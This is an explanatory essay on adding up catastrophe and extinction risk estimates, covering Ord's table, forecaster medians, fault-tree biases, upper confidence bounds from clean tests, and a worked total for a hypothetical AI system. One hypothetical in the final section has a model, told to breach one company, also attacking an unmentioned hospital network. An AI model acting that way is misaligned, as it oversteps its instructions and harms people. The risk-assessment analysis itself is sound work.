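Every estimate of the risk of human extinction is largely a judgement, because nobody can run tests and count failures as aircraft manufacturers do with parts. Some people have published estimates for both the separate causes and the total, so it is possible to check whether the causes add up to the total.

### Ord's nine causes and one in six

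In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total chance of *existential catastrophe* over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The term means human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. It excludes disasters that might kill billions but from which humanity could recover, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) notes. Ord's estimate drew headlines and has been influential since, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023).

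| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with aims that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
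| **Sum** | **19.0%** |
| **Total if the causes are independent** | **17.8%** |
| **Ord's stated total** | **1 in 6, or 16.7%** |

The first four rows make up 98% of the sum. Tripling the estimate for nuclear war would add only 0.2 percentage points, while raising the AI estimate by a third would add more than three. Ord also gives unforeseen risks their own row, so his list includes a figure for most of the remainder.

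His total is lower than both the sum and the independence figure, but rounding can explain that. The independence figure of 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, whereas the plain sum is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. The entries are round numbers too. If "1 in 30" stands for anything from 1 in 25 to 1 in 35, the sum could vary by more than 2 points because of the two rows with that figure. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that his numbers were meant to show "the right order of magnitude", so the gap of 2.3 points between his sum and his total doesn't indicate a mistake.

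Dependence between the risks could also explain the gap. If the risks were independent, they would overlap by about 1.1 percentage points, and a total of exactly 1 in 6 would need about twice that. Some extra overlap is plausible, because poor cooperation between governments would probably increase the risk from both pandemics and AI. The table alone can't show how much of the gap comes from rounding and how much from dependence.

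Overlap also affects how much removing one risk lowers the total. If Ord's causes are independent, eliminating the 10% risk from AI lowers the total by 9.1 points, from 17.8% to 8.7%. If the other causes together had a 90% chance of ending civilisation, eliminating the same risk would lower the total by only one point, from 91% to 90%. In an online discussion of research by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Adam Elga wrote that such interactions make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and that Ord says so in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Another participant replied that risks of 10% are low enough for the difference to be very small.

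### Humanity can go extinct only once

Two parts of a dam can both fail in one earthquake, but once one threat has wiped out humanity, another can't. "The chance of extinction from AI" can therefore mean either the chance that AI would cause extinction if nothing else did so first, or the chance that AI actually causes it.

Suppose two independent threats would each have a 20% chance of causing extinction this century if the other didn't exist. If both would have caused it, each is equally likely to come first. The total chance of extinction is 36%. Each threat has an 18% chance of being the actual cause, which is the 16% chance that only that threat would have caused extinction plus half of the 4% chance that both would have.

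| What each figure means | Each threat | Sum | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from this threat if the other were absent | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Chance that this threat is the actual cause | 18% | 36% | 32.8% |

Under the second meaning, the causes are disjoint, so the sum is exact and the independence formula gives too low a total because it subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist. If Ord's rows had this meaning, his total should be 19%. His 1 in 6 fits the first meaning a little better, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his AI estimate.

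An extinction can have more than one cause. For example, a nuclear war might kill most people and a pandemic the survivors. If a survey counts an extinction under every cause that contributed, it counts this one twice and the sum is too high. If it counts only causes responsible for more than half of the deaths, it omits an extinction with three equal causes and the sum is too low. A final row for mixed causes would include the extinctions that the second rule omits.

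Separate teams could count a virus that someone designed with an AI system's help under either AI or biology, so they would have to agree on a rule, as they would for sabotage.

### What a forecasting tournament asked, and left out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 forecasters working through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They included experts in relevant fields and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

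*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median totals for the period up to 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The tournament also asked about extinction from AI, from nuclear weapons, and from causes that humans don't produce, such as asteroids. Forecasters gave AI the highest figure of the three, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results. But the main tournament had no questions about extinction from engineered or natural pathogens. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* explains that the tournament's funders worried about *information hazards*, the risk that the answers might help someone do harm. The question about non-human causes also explicitly excluded natural pathogens.

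The listed causes therefore can't set an upper limit on the total. Pandemics account for about 18% of the sum in Ord's table, and a list without them would miss that share. A careful forecaster in the tournament who took pandemics seriously should have given a total well above the sum of the listed causes. If a forecaster is consistent and assigns each extinction to one cause, the difference is the probability of extinction from unlisted causes, including pathogens.

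*The Extinction Tournament* also compares the totals with Ord's and finds that his is 16 times the superforecasters' and 2.5 times the experts'. Part of that difference comes from the questions, since Ord counted irreversible collapse as well as extinction, and his hundred years run to 2120. The definition can matter a lot, as the superforecasters' median in the tournament is nine times as high for catastrophe as for extinction.

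### Why medians don't add

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. Even if a list covers everything and every forecaster is consistent, the median forecasts for the causes may not add up to the median total. In this invented example, three forecasters agree on the total but disagree about where the danger lies:

| | AI | Nuclear war | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
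| First forecaster | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Average | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

The medians for the causes add to 3%, a quarter of the total on which all three forecasters agree. The medians can also add to more than the agreed total. If each forecaster gave 5% to two of the causes and 0% to the third, and each gave the 0% to a different cause, the medians would add to 15% while every forecaster's total would be 10%.

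Averages can be added, as with the expected losses from cyberattacks, but one extreme answer can dominate an average. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the average is about 0.6%, six times what almost everyone said. This is a good reason to report the median for a single forecast, but not to add medians together.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* also discusses the geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts and takes the nth root. In the table it gives about 2.2% for each cause and 6.5% for the sum. Adding the geometric means of the parts can understate the geometric mean of the totals but never overstate it, whereas adding medians can do either. The sum of geometric means is therefore a poor choice of upper bound.

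The simplest remedy is to add up each forecaster's own figures and then take the median of the sums, which gives the correct 12% in this example. This works only if the same people judge every cause. AI developers usually have biologists judge the biological threat and security specialists judge the cyber threat, so no one has a full set of figures to add. They would have to use averages instead of medians, or ask some people to judge all the threats.

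### Branches missing from a diagram

Ord had to estimate risks that nobody has foreseen. An experiment from the 1970s suggests that people set such estimates too low. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe showing college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full version, which had six main branches plus one for all other problems. Two other groups saw versions with three of the six branches missing. All the students then divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

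| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First shortened tree (29) | Second shortened tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Missing | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

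Students gave "all other problems" 14% in the first shortened tree. If they had noticed which branches were missing and moved those branches' shares there, they would have given it 46.8%. In the second tree, they gave it 22.7% instead of 61.1%. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches that remained.

Expertise helped only somewhat. Slovic and his co-authors repeated the test with car mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the first shortened tree gave "other" 21.5%, while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. The groups were small (16 and 13 people).

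The students may have reasonably taken the diagram as a hint, since people who draw such diagrams usually include the main problems, although the instructions warned them that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The figures treated as correct come from other people's judgements instead of records of real breakdowns, so the experiment measures inconsistency between groups, not errors about cars.

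The answers had to add to 100, so this test couldn't show whether a shorter list makes the whole problem look smaller. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. For AI, this suggests that a short list of threats could lower a direct estimate of the total as well as the sum, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

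Underestimating the share of risk from unlisted threats can make the total much too low. Suppose the listed threats add to 1% and an assessor judges, like the students with the first shortened tree, that unlisted ones make up 14% of the total. The total would then be 1%/0.86, or about 1.2%. If the correct share were 46.8%, the total would be about 1.9%.

### Parts that add to more than the whole

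*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an effect in the other direction, in which people gave a branch more importance when the diagram showed it as two branches. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general account of such judgements, proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. A more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind, so "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" seems a more likely cause of death than "natural causes", although both cover the same deaths.

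Separately judged parts tend to add to more than the judged whole, which psychologists call *subadditivity*. One of Tversky and Koehler's tests resembles the way separate teams work. Each participant took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. No couple can belong to two of these categories, so correct answers for the ten digits can't add to more than 100%, but the participants' answers did. Participants couldn't have taken the question as a hint that their category was common, because their own telephone number determined which category they were asked about.

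They also found that people's judgements do add to 100% when there are only two possibilities. A team that checks each estimate by asking for the chance that the threat won't occur will therefore usually find no problem, even if its estimates for five threats add to far too much. The excess was larger when the evidence fitted several possibilities at once. For example, news that an AI system is unusually good at chemistry might raise the estimates for both chemical and biological weapons by more than it should.

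Asking for frequencies, such as the number of cases in 1,000, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect also isn't universal. In later experiments, spelling out unlikely examples of a category made people judge the whole category less probable. A team that asks about "a catastrophe caused by sabotage of grain shipments or any other cyberattack" might get a lower figure than one that asks about "a catastrophe caused by a cyberattack".

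Ord's table provides little evidence of subadditivity. His estimates for the separate risks add up to more than his total, as subadditivity would predict, but rounding and ordinary overlap between the risks explain the gap equally well.

A sum of expert threat probabilities may contain both errors. Omitted threats make it too low, while judging the listed ones separately tends to make it too high. Their sizes depend on different things, namely how much danger the list leaves out and how finely it divides the rest. Suppose the listed threats have a true sum of 2%, which separate judging inflates to 2.5%:

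| True risk from unlisted threats | Assessor's figure for them | Published total | True total, if no threats overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The experts judged the listed threats the same way in both rows, but the published total of 2.5% is a valid ceiling in the first row and one percentage point too low in the second. Adding threats to the list would capture some of the missing danger but would also inflate the sum further, so if the total rose from 2.5% to 3%, the team couldn't tell how much new danger it had found. Scaling the sum down to correct for subadditivity would be risky for anyone who wants a ceiling, because the evidence for the effect comes from questions about couples and causes of death, and nobody has measured its size for AI threats.

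## Tests with no failures: combining upper confidence bounds

Nobody knows how often expert judgements of extinction risk are too low. With test results, a developer can at least calculate how often its method would give a figure that is too low. After a series of tests without a failure, it can state an *upper confidence bound*, a figure calculated by a method whose results are above the true probability with a stated reliability, such as 95%. A developer that adds several of these bounds has to account for the chance that some of them are too low, as well as for the risks themselves.

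### A thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer tests an AI system against four threats. Each test imitates one complete attempt to cause a catastrophe, and the system fails if the attempt gets past every safeguard. The developer runs 1,000 tests for each threat, and the system passes them all. The developer also expects one real attempt of each kind in the period it is assessing. If it expected ten of each kind, the bounds below would be up to ten times as high.

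If a threat's true failure probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.299%.

If p were above 0.299%, a clean result would be less than 5% likely. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. It isn't the chance that this threat's p is below 0.299%, which also depends on what the developer knew before testing.

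A quick approximation is the *rule of three*, which puts the bound at 3/n after n clean tests, or 0.3% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that the usual formula for a margin of error does not work in this situation. The formula calculates the margin from the observed failure rate, so with no failures the margin is zero, whether there was one test or a million.

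Other valid formulas can give much higher bounds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality and acknowledges that this may greatly overestimate the failure probability. After 1,000 clean tests, the inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9%, thirteen times the exact bound of 0.299%. A developer would need about 167,000 clean tests to bring the Hoeffding bound down to 0.299%.

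The developer can turn its 4,000 clean tests into a total in three ways:

| Method | Bound for each threat | Total | Guaranteed reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add four 95% bounds | 0.299% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Add four 98.75% bounds | 0.437% | 1.75% | 95% |
| Calculate one joint bound from all the tests | Not needed | 0.30% | 95% |

The highest total is nearly six times the lowest, although the system and the test results are the same.

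### Error rates add

The 80% in the first row comes from applying the union bound to the errors. Let U₁ to Uₖ be upper bounds on the probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and suppose that the method behind each Uᵢ gives too low a figure with probability at most aᵢ. If every bound is correct, then

p₁ + … + pₖ ≤ U₁ + … + Uₖ.

The sum of the bounds can therefore be too low only if at least one bound is too low. The chance of that is at most a₁ + … + aₖ, however the errors are related. For example, the sum of four bounds with error rates of 5% each has an error rate of at most 20%.

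An example shows how the error rate can reach 20%. Suppose four threats each have a true probability of 0.3%, and each team's method gives an upper bound of exactly 0.3% in 95% of assessments and zero in the other 5%. If no two methods go wrong in the same assessment, the sum is too low in 20% of assessments. If they go wrong independently, it is too low in 18.5%, and if they always go wrong together, in 5%. The worst case requires that errors never coincide and that correct bounds have no margin above the true probabilities, since a higher bound for one threat could make up for a bound that is too low for another.

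To guarantee 95% confidence in the bound on the total without knowing how the errors are related, the developer can divide the 5% error rate equally among the four threats, giving each 1.25%. Each threat's bound then rises to 1 − 0.0125^(1/1000), or about 0.437%, as shown in the second row of the table. *CENTRY* similarly divides an allowed failure probability evenly among three component risks and every future monitoring step. If the allowed probability were 5% over twelve monthly steps, each component would get about 0.14% per month.

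An even division is simple but can be wasteful, as *CENTRY* notes. Suppose the developer had run only 100 tests for the fourth threat. Dividing the 5% evenly would give a total of 5.6%. Giving the fourth threat ten times as much of the error as each of the others would lower the total to about 4.9%, because a larger share of the error reduces a bound most where there are few tests. The developer has to choose the division before it sees the results, because otherwise it could try several and report the lowest total.

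### One bound from all 4,000 tests

To calculate the joint bound, group the tests into 1,000 rounds, each with one test for every threat. Let s be the sum of the four failure probabilities. The chance that a whole round is clean is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

For a given s, this product is largest when the four probabilities are equal, so it is at most (1 − s/4)⁴. The chance that all 1,000 rounds are clean is then at most (1 − s/4)⁴⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

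s = 4 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4000)) ≈ 0.2995%.

If the sum were any higher, the chance of 4,000 tests without a failure would be below 5%, however the risk was divided among the threats. The joint bound is much lower than the sum of the separate bounds because a total risk of 0.3% is almost equally likely to cause at least one failure in 1,000 rounds whether it comes from one threat or four. By the union bound, s is also an upper bound on the probability that at least one of the four threats leads to catastrophe. Pathways not on the list still need a separate term.

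The same calculation shows how pessimistic the 80% guarantee is for independent tests. The first total is too low only if s is above 1.20%, and the chance of 4,000 clean tests would then be at most 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If the tests for each threat had produced many failures instead, chance errors in the four results would partly cancel. If those errors followed bell curves of equal width, the sum of four 95% bounds would be too low only about 0.05% of the time. Shared errors, such as those from a faulty grading program that all four teams use, can undo this advantage.

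Health agencies often add upper bounds anyway when people face several carcinogens. In *Plausible Upper Bounds*, Cogliano (1997) found from four case studies that the true total became less likely to be as high as the sum as the number of risks grew, but that the sum was not misleading. He suggests adjusting the sum downward to get a more plausible bound. For the four AI threats, the adjustment would be large, from 1.20% to 0.30%.

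Pooling helps less when the numbers of tests are uneven. If the fourth threat had only 100 clean tests, the joint bound would be 2.95%, the same as the bound for that threat alone, because all the risk could come from it. More tests for the other three threats wouldn't lower the joint bound. Engineers face a similar problem when they test the parts of a system separately. The safety consultancy Adelard's list of *research papers* includes a 2020 method by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo for deriving a conservative bound on a software system's failure probability from failure-free tests of its components.

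### What the tests have to be like

The joint bound requires independent tests. Suppose the 1,000 tests for a threat consist of 50 attacks, each worded in 20 slightly different ways, and the wording never affects the result. The developer has only 50 independent tests, and the 95% bound is 5.8% instead of 0.30%. The external reviewers had the same concern about DeepMind's awareness tests.

An assessor who isn't sure whether tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds from the assessor's confidence that the tests are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor may eventually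 become less confident in a system as it passes more tests.

An example shows how this can happen. Before testing, an assessor thinks a failure probability of 0.1% and one of 1% are equally likely. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that every test just repeats the first. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the failure probability is 1% drops from 50% to 11%. But after 3,000 it is back up to 34%, and after 10,000 it is almost 50% again. Even a system with a failure probability of 0.1% would be unlikely to pass 10,000 independent tests, so by then the assessor has concluded that the tests were repeats, which provide almost no information about the system.

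The tests must also represent the attempts that the system will face, and the developer must notice every failure. If a grading program misses half of the failures, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures support a bound of only 0.60%. Representing real attempts is probably harder for AI misuse than for most engineering, because attackers look for weak points. A test set drawn from typical requests could miss a method that all attackers would use once somebody found it.

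Finally, the developer must fix its rule in advance. With a true failure probability of 0.3%, a set of 1,000 tests has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it has no failures. A developer that runs up to ten sets and reports the first clean one has a 40% chance of finding one, even if it patches the system after each failed set, unless the patches work. The rule must also cover results that aren't clean. For example, the developer could commit to calculating the joint bound from the pooled number of failures, whatever it is, which would raise the bound to about 0.47% after a single failure. If it used the joint bound only for clean results and another 95% method otherwise, the two methods' error rates could add up to as much as 10%.

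Some methods let a developer use the results so far to decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs an upper bound on the probability of a kind of failure that the tests haven't yet shown. The bound changes with each test and, with high probability, never falls below the true value, so testing can stop as soon as the bound drops below the developer's threshold. Kinds of failure that have already appeared need a separate estimate. The method also assumes that each test input is an independent draw from the same source, so the bound might not cover a new method of attack.

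### Means add and percentiles don't

Experts often express their uncertainty about a threat as a distribution. Suppose four teams each have a lognormal estimate with a median of 0.01% and a 95th percentile of 0.1%. Each estimate has a mean of about 0.0266%. The mean of the total is the sum of the four means, about 0.107%, whether or not the estimates are independent.

The four 95th percentiles add to 0.4%, but the total's 95th percentile depends on how the estimates are related:

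| Relation between the four estimates | Mean of the total | 95th percentile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.107% | About 0.33% |
| All rise and fall together | 0.107% | 0.40% |
| Worst possible arrangement | 0.107% | About 0.78% |

If the estimates are independent, adding the percentiles gives too high a total, because four teams are unlikely to all be far too low at once. Some kinds of dependence between the estimates are nearly twice as bad as having them all move together.

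When the estimates move together, their most extreme values all fall in the same few cases. Those cases lie far above the total's 95th percentile, so they don't affect it. In the worst arrangement, all four estimates are high in the same 5% of cases, but their most extreme values fall in different cases within that 5%, so the total is at least 0.78% in all of them.

A simpler example has two threats, each with a 4% chance of being a 1% risk and a 96% chance of being no risk. The 95th percentile for each is zero, so the percentiles add to zero. If the threats are independent, there is a 7.84% chance that at least one is a 1% risk, which makes the total's 95th percentile 1%. Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, use an example of this kind and then prove that, for quantities with finite means, the sum of the percentiles is at least as high as the total's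 percentile at every level only if the quantities all move together.

Their proof relies on the fact that the mean of a total equals the sum of the separate means. The mean of any quantity is the average of its percentiles over all levels from 0 to 100, so if adding percentiles gives too high a figure at one level, it must give too low a figure at another. In the lognormal example, if the estimates are independent, the sum is too high at the 95th percentile and too low at the 50th, where the four medians add to 0.04% but the total's median is about 0.07%.

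Banks have studied this problem because they use percentiles to measure possible losses. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) warns that adding up the percentiles from a company's separate units doesn't guarantee a bound on its overall risk. It also quotes a finding by Paul Embrechts and co-authors that knowing the losses are positively correlated typically doesn't lower the worst case by much. For the dam failures, by contrast, a strong form of positive dependence was enough to make the independence formula a valid upper bound.

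Even slight dependence can matter at very high percentiles. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of default, with correlations below 0.1. At the 99.9th percentile, the worst-case loss is 50 times what an analyst would calculate before seeing a once-in-a-thousand-years event. If the borrowers defaulted independently, that percentile would be about 20 defaults. But correlations below 0.1 still allow a probability of just over 0.1% that all 1,000 default in a crash.

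A developer that wants an upper bound on the total's 95th percentile can ask each team for the average over the worst 5% of its distribution and add the results. In the lognormal example, each average is about 0.215% and the sum is 0.86%. The total's 95th percentile can't exceed this sum, however the teams' uncertainties are related. If the developer only wants a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, it should add the means instead, since each mean is a threat's probability averaged over the team's uncertainty.

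### When 5% doubt outweighs the bound

A safety case usually makes a true-or-false claim, for example that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* argues that a decision-maker also needs to know how confident to be in the claim, ideally as a probability.

British nuclear experts faced this question in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software meant to protect the Sizewell B reactor. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted this.

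In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe reasoning that seemed to play a part in claims about software dependability. People were fairly confident that the software's probability of failure was below one in 10,000, so they claimed only one in 1,000 and treated that figure as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether this is ever justified.

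Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − a that a threat's probability is at most u, and knows nothing else about it. If the bound is correct, the chance of catastrophe is at most u. If it is wrong, the chance could be as high as 1. Averaging over both cases gives

P(catastrophe) ≤ (1 − a)u + a = u + a − ua.

The result is never lower than a, however small u is. To treat a bound of one in 1,000 as certain, the nuclear experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in a bound of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider the formula too conservative to be practical when there is no other evidence.

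For an AI threat with u = 0.25% and a = 5%, the formula gives 5.24%. Four such threats add to about 21%, although the bounds themselves add to only 1%. Most of the 21% comes from the four doubts of 5%. A joint bound of 0.3% with the same confidence would give 5.3%, because it contains only one such doubt. (The formula treats confidence as a degree of belief, so it applies to a bound from tests only if the assessor is willing to adopt the test's 95% as a belief.)

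### Evidence that reduces the doubt

A total of 21% assumes that whenever a bound is wrong, catastrophe is certain. If that were so, the first test would have shown it. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case again after further clean tests. Their example starts from a bound of 0.05%:

| Further clean tests | 90% initial confidence | 95% initial confidence | 99% initial confidence |
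|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

For the AI threats, 50 further tests without a failure would lower each figure from 5.24% to about 0.29%, and the sum from 21% to about 1.15%. The worst remaining case is that a bound is wrong and the true failure probability is about 2%, which is high enough to matter but low enough that 50 tests could all pass. The tests have to be new, because the original 95% confidence may already be based on the old ones.

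Even millions more tests can't bring the figure below the original bound. The assessor said only that the probability of failure was probably below 0.05%, so the worst case puts it at exactly 0.05%. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert may also believe there is some chance that the system has no faults. If the expert starts with 99% confidence in the bound, including 90% confidence that the system is perfect, 1,000 clean tests would lower the figure to 0.0032%. Such a belief could be reasonable for a very simple system that engineers have verified mathematically, perhaps a switch that disconnects a server, but it would be hard to justify for a large language model.

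Later work lets assessors use more of what they know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method that takes every prior distribution consistent with the evidence, updates each with the test results and reports the worst outcome. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the result approaches that of an ordinary calculation with a complete prior.

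Further tests reduce only doubts about problems that tests can reveal. If the 5% is the chance that the tests don't resemble real attacks, another 50 clean tests of the same kind would do little to lower it. Tests can also miss faults in deployment. Anthropic had to raise an earlier weapons rating because its filters had been off for some traffic.

An assessor can deal with such doubts by limiting how bad things could be when the bound is wrong. If the threat's probability would then be at most m instead of 1, the formula becomes

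P(catastrophe) ≤ (1 − a)u + am.

For example, attackers with full help from the AI system might still have only a 2% chance of successfully producing and releasing a virus. With m = 2%, the ceiling for each threat is about 0.34%, and the ceilings for four threats add up to 1.35%. With m = 10%, the total is 2.95%. The evidence for m must not depend on the tests in doubt, so it would have to come from a source such as the record of past attacks or a separate study of the steps that the AI system can't help with.

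## A worked total for a hypothetical AI system

A developer with several threat estimates has to make all of these corrections in a single calculation. This example uses invented probabilities for a hypothetical system, in round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

### One system, one year, one threshold

The system is a language model that its developer offers to the public over the internet, together with the model's tools and safeguards. Stolen copies of the model also count as part of the system. A catastrophe is a linked series of events that the system helps to cause and that kills at least 1,000 people. The total covers the first year after release, and it includes a catastrophe if the act that set it off, such as a theft or an attack, happened during that year.

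Published definitions of catastrophe vary widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. That is about 4% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The estimate covers every AI system in the world and uses a much lower threshold, so it can't be used to check a total for one system.

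The teams must therefore all use the threshold of 1,000 deaths or a lower one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires compatible definitions and explicit treatment of overlap and dependence before scores for different AI pathways are combined.

Four teams report upper bounds for the year: 0.20% for biological misuse, 0.30% for cyber misuse, 0.25% for misaligned action by the model, and 0.15% for automated research that speeds up dangerous technology. These bounds add up to 0.90%.

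### From 0.90% to 1.20%

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the four teams' bounds | | 0.90% |
| Allow for theft of the model in the biological figure | +0.10% | 1.00% |
| Add lesser harms that are catastrophic together | +0.05% | 1.05% |
| Add unlisted routes | +0.20% | 1.25% |
| Subtract the overlap between cyber misuse and misaligned action | −0.05% | 1.20% |

The biological team tested the model with its safeguards on, so its 0.20% figure assumes that nobody steals the weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) constructs a bound of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant. Its central claim begins "If safeguards are kept in place", and a separate claim covers that condition. The second claim rests partly on a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That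 judgement may be enough for a step in an argument, but adding up the risks requires a numerical probability.

Theft matters because a stolen model loses most of its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the model's developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes security in its plan against misuse for the same reason. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on models that anyone can download "effectively meaningless", and a stolen model would be much like one of these.

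The developer also loses the ability to react, because nobody can restrict access to a copy on a thief's computer. By contrast, Clymer and his co-authors simulate a case where someone finds a method that defeats every safeguard but the developer can still respond. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, and the developer needs only one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

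Suppose the security team puts the chance of theft during the year at 1% at most, and the biological team puts the chance of a biological catastrophe after a theft at 10% at most. Then

P(biological catastrophe) ≤ 0.20% + 1% × 10% = 0.30%.

Weighting the 0.20% by the 99% chance of no theft would give a total of 0.298%, so the simpler formula is almost as accurate. The 10% has to include attacks in later years, because each catastrophe is counted in the year of the act that set it off, which here is the theft.

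The other three teams had already allowed for theft. If none of them had, the developer could make one correction instead of four. It could ask for the chance of *any* catastrophe after a theft, multiply it by the chance of theft, and add the result once. If the chance of any catastrophe after a theft were also 10%, the sum would still be 1.00%.

The next 0.05% is for events that each kill fewer than 1,000 people but pass the threshold together, which no single team had counted. The remaining 0.20% is for unlisted routes, and the developer has to choose it by judgement. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a so far untested method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It allows an assessor to give an upper bound for residual risk or explicitly decline to estimate it, but never to treat it as zero without saying so. A developer that declined to estimate the remainder here would have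 to publish "1.00% plus unlisted routes".

The remainder doesn't cover everything that might follow from a break-in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), warns that training methods are harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone could use stolen methods to build a similar model. The definition above includes only copies of the original, so the total excludes any catastrophe caused by that similar model. A government worried about such a catastrophe would need a broader definition.

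Finally, some catastrophes count as both cyber misuse and misaligned action. For example, a criminal might tell the model to break into one company, and the model might then also attack a hospital network that nobody had mentioned. As with the dams, the developer can subtract an overlap only if it can show that the overlap exists. If it claims an overlap of at least 0.05%, it must also make the uncomfortable admission that its system has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year.

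### How much confidence 1.20% deserves

The total depends on nine separately bounded quantities: the four original figures, the chance of theft, the chance of catastrophe after a theft, the combined lesser harms, the remainder and the overlap. Eight are upper bounds and the overlap is a lower bound, but an error in any of the nine could make the total too low.

If each of the nine bounds has 95% confidence, their error rates could add up to 45%, so the guaranteed confidence in the 1.20% total is 55%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the total, the developer has to divide a 5% error rate among the nine bounds. An equal split gives each bound an error rate of 0.56%, or about 99.44% confidence.

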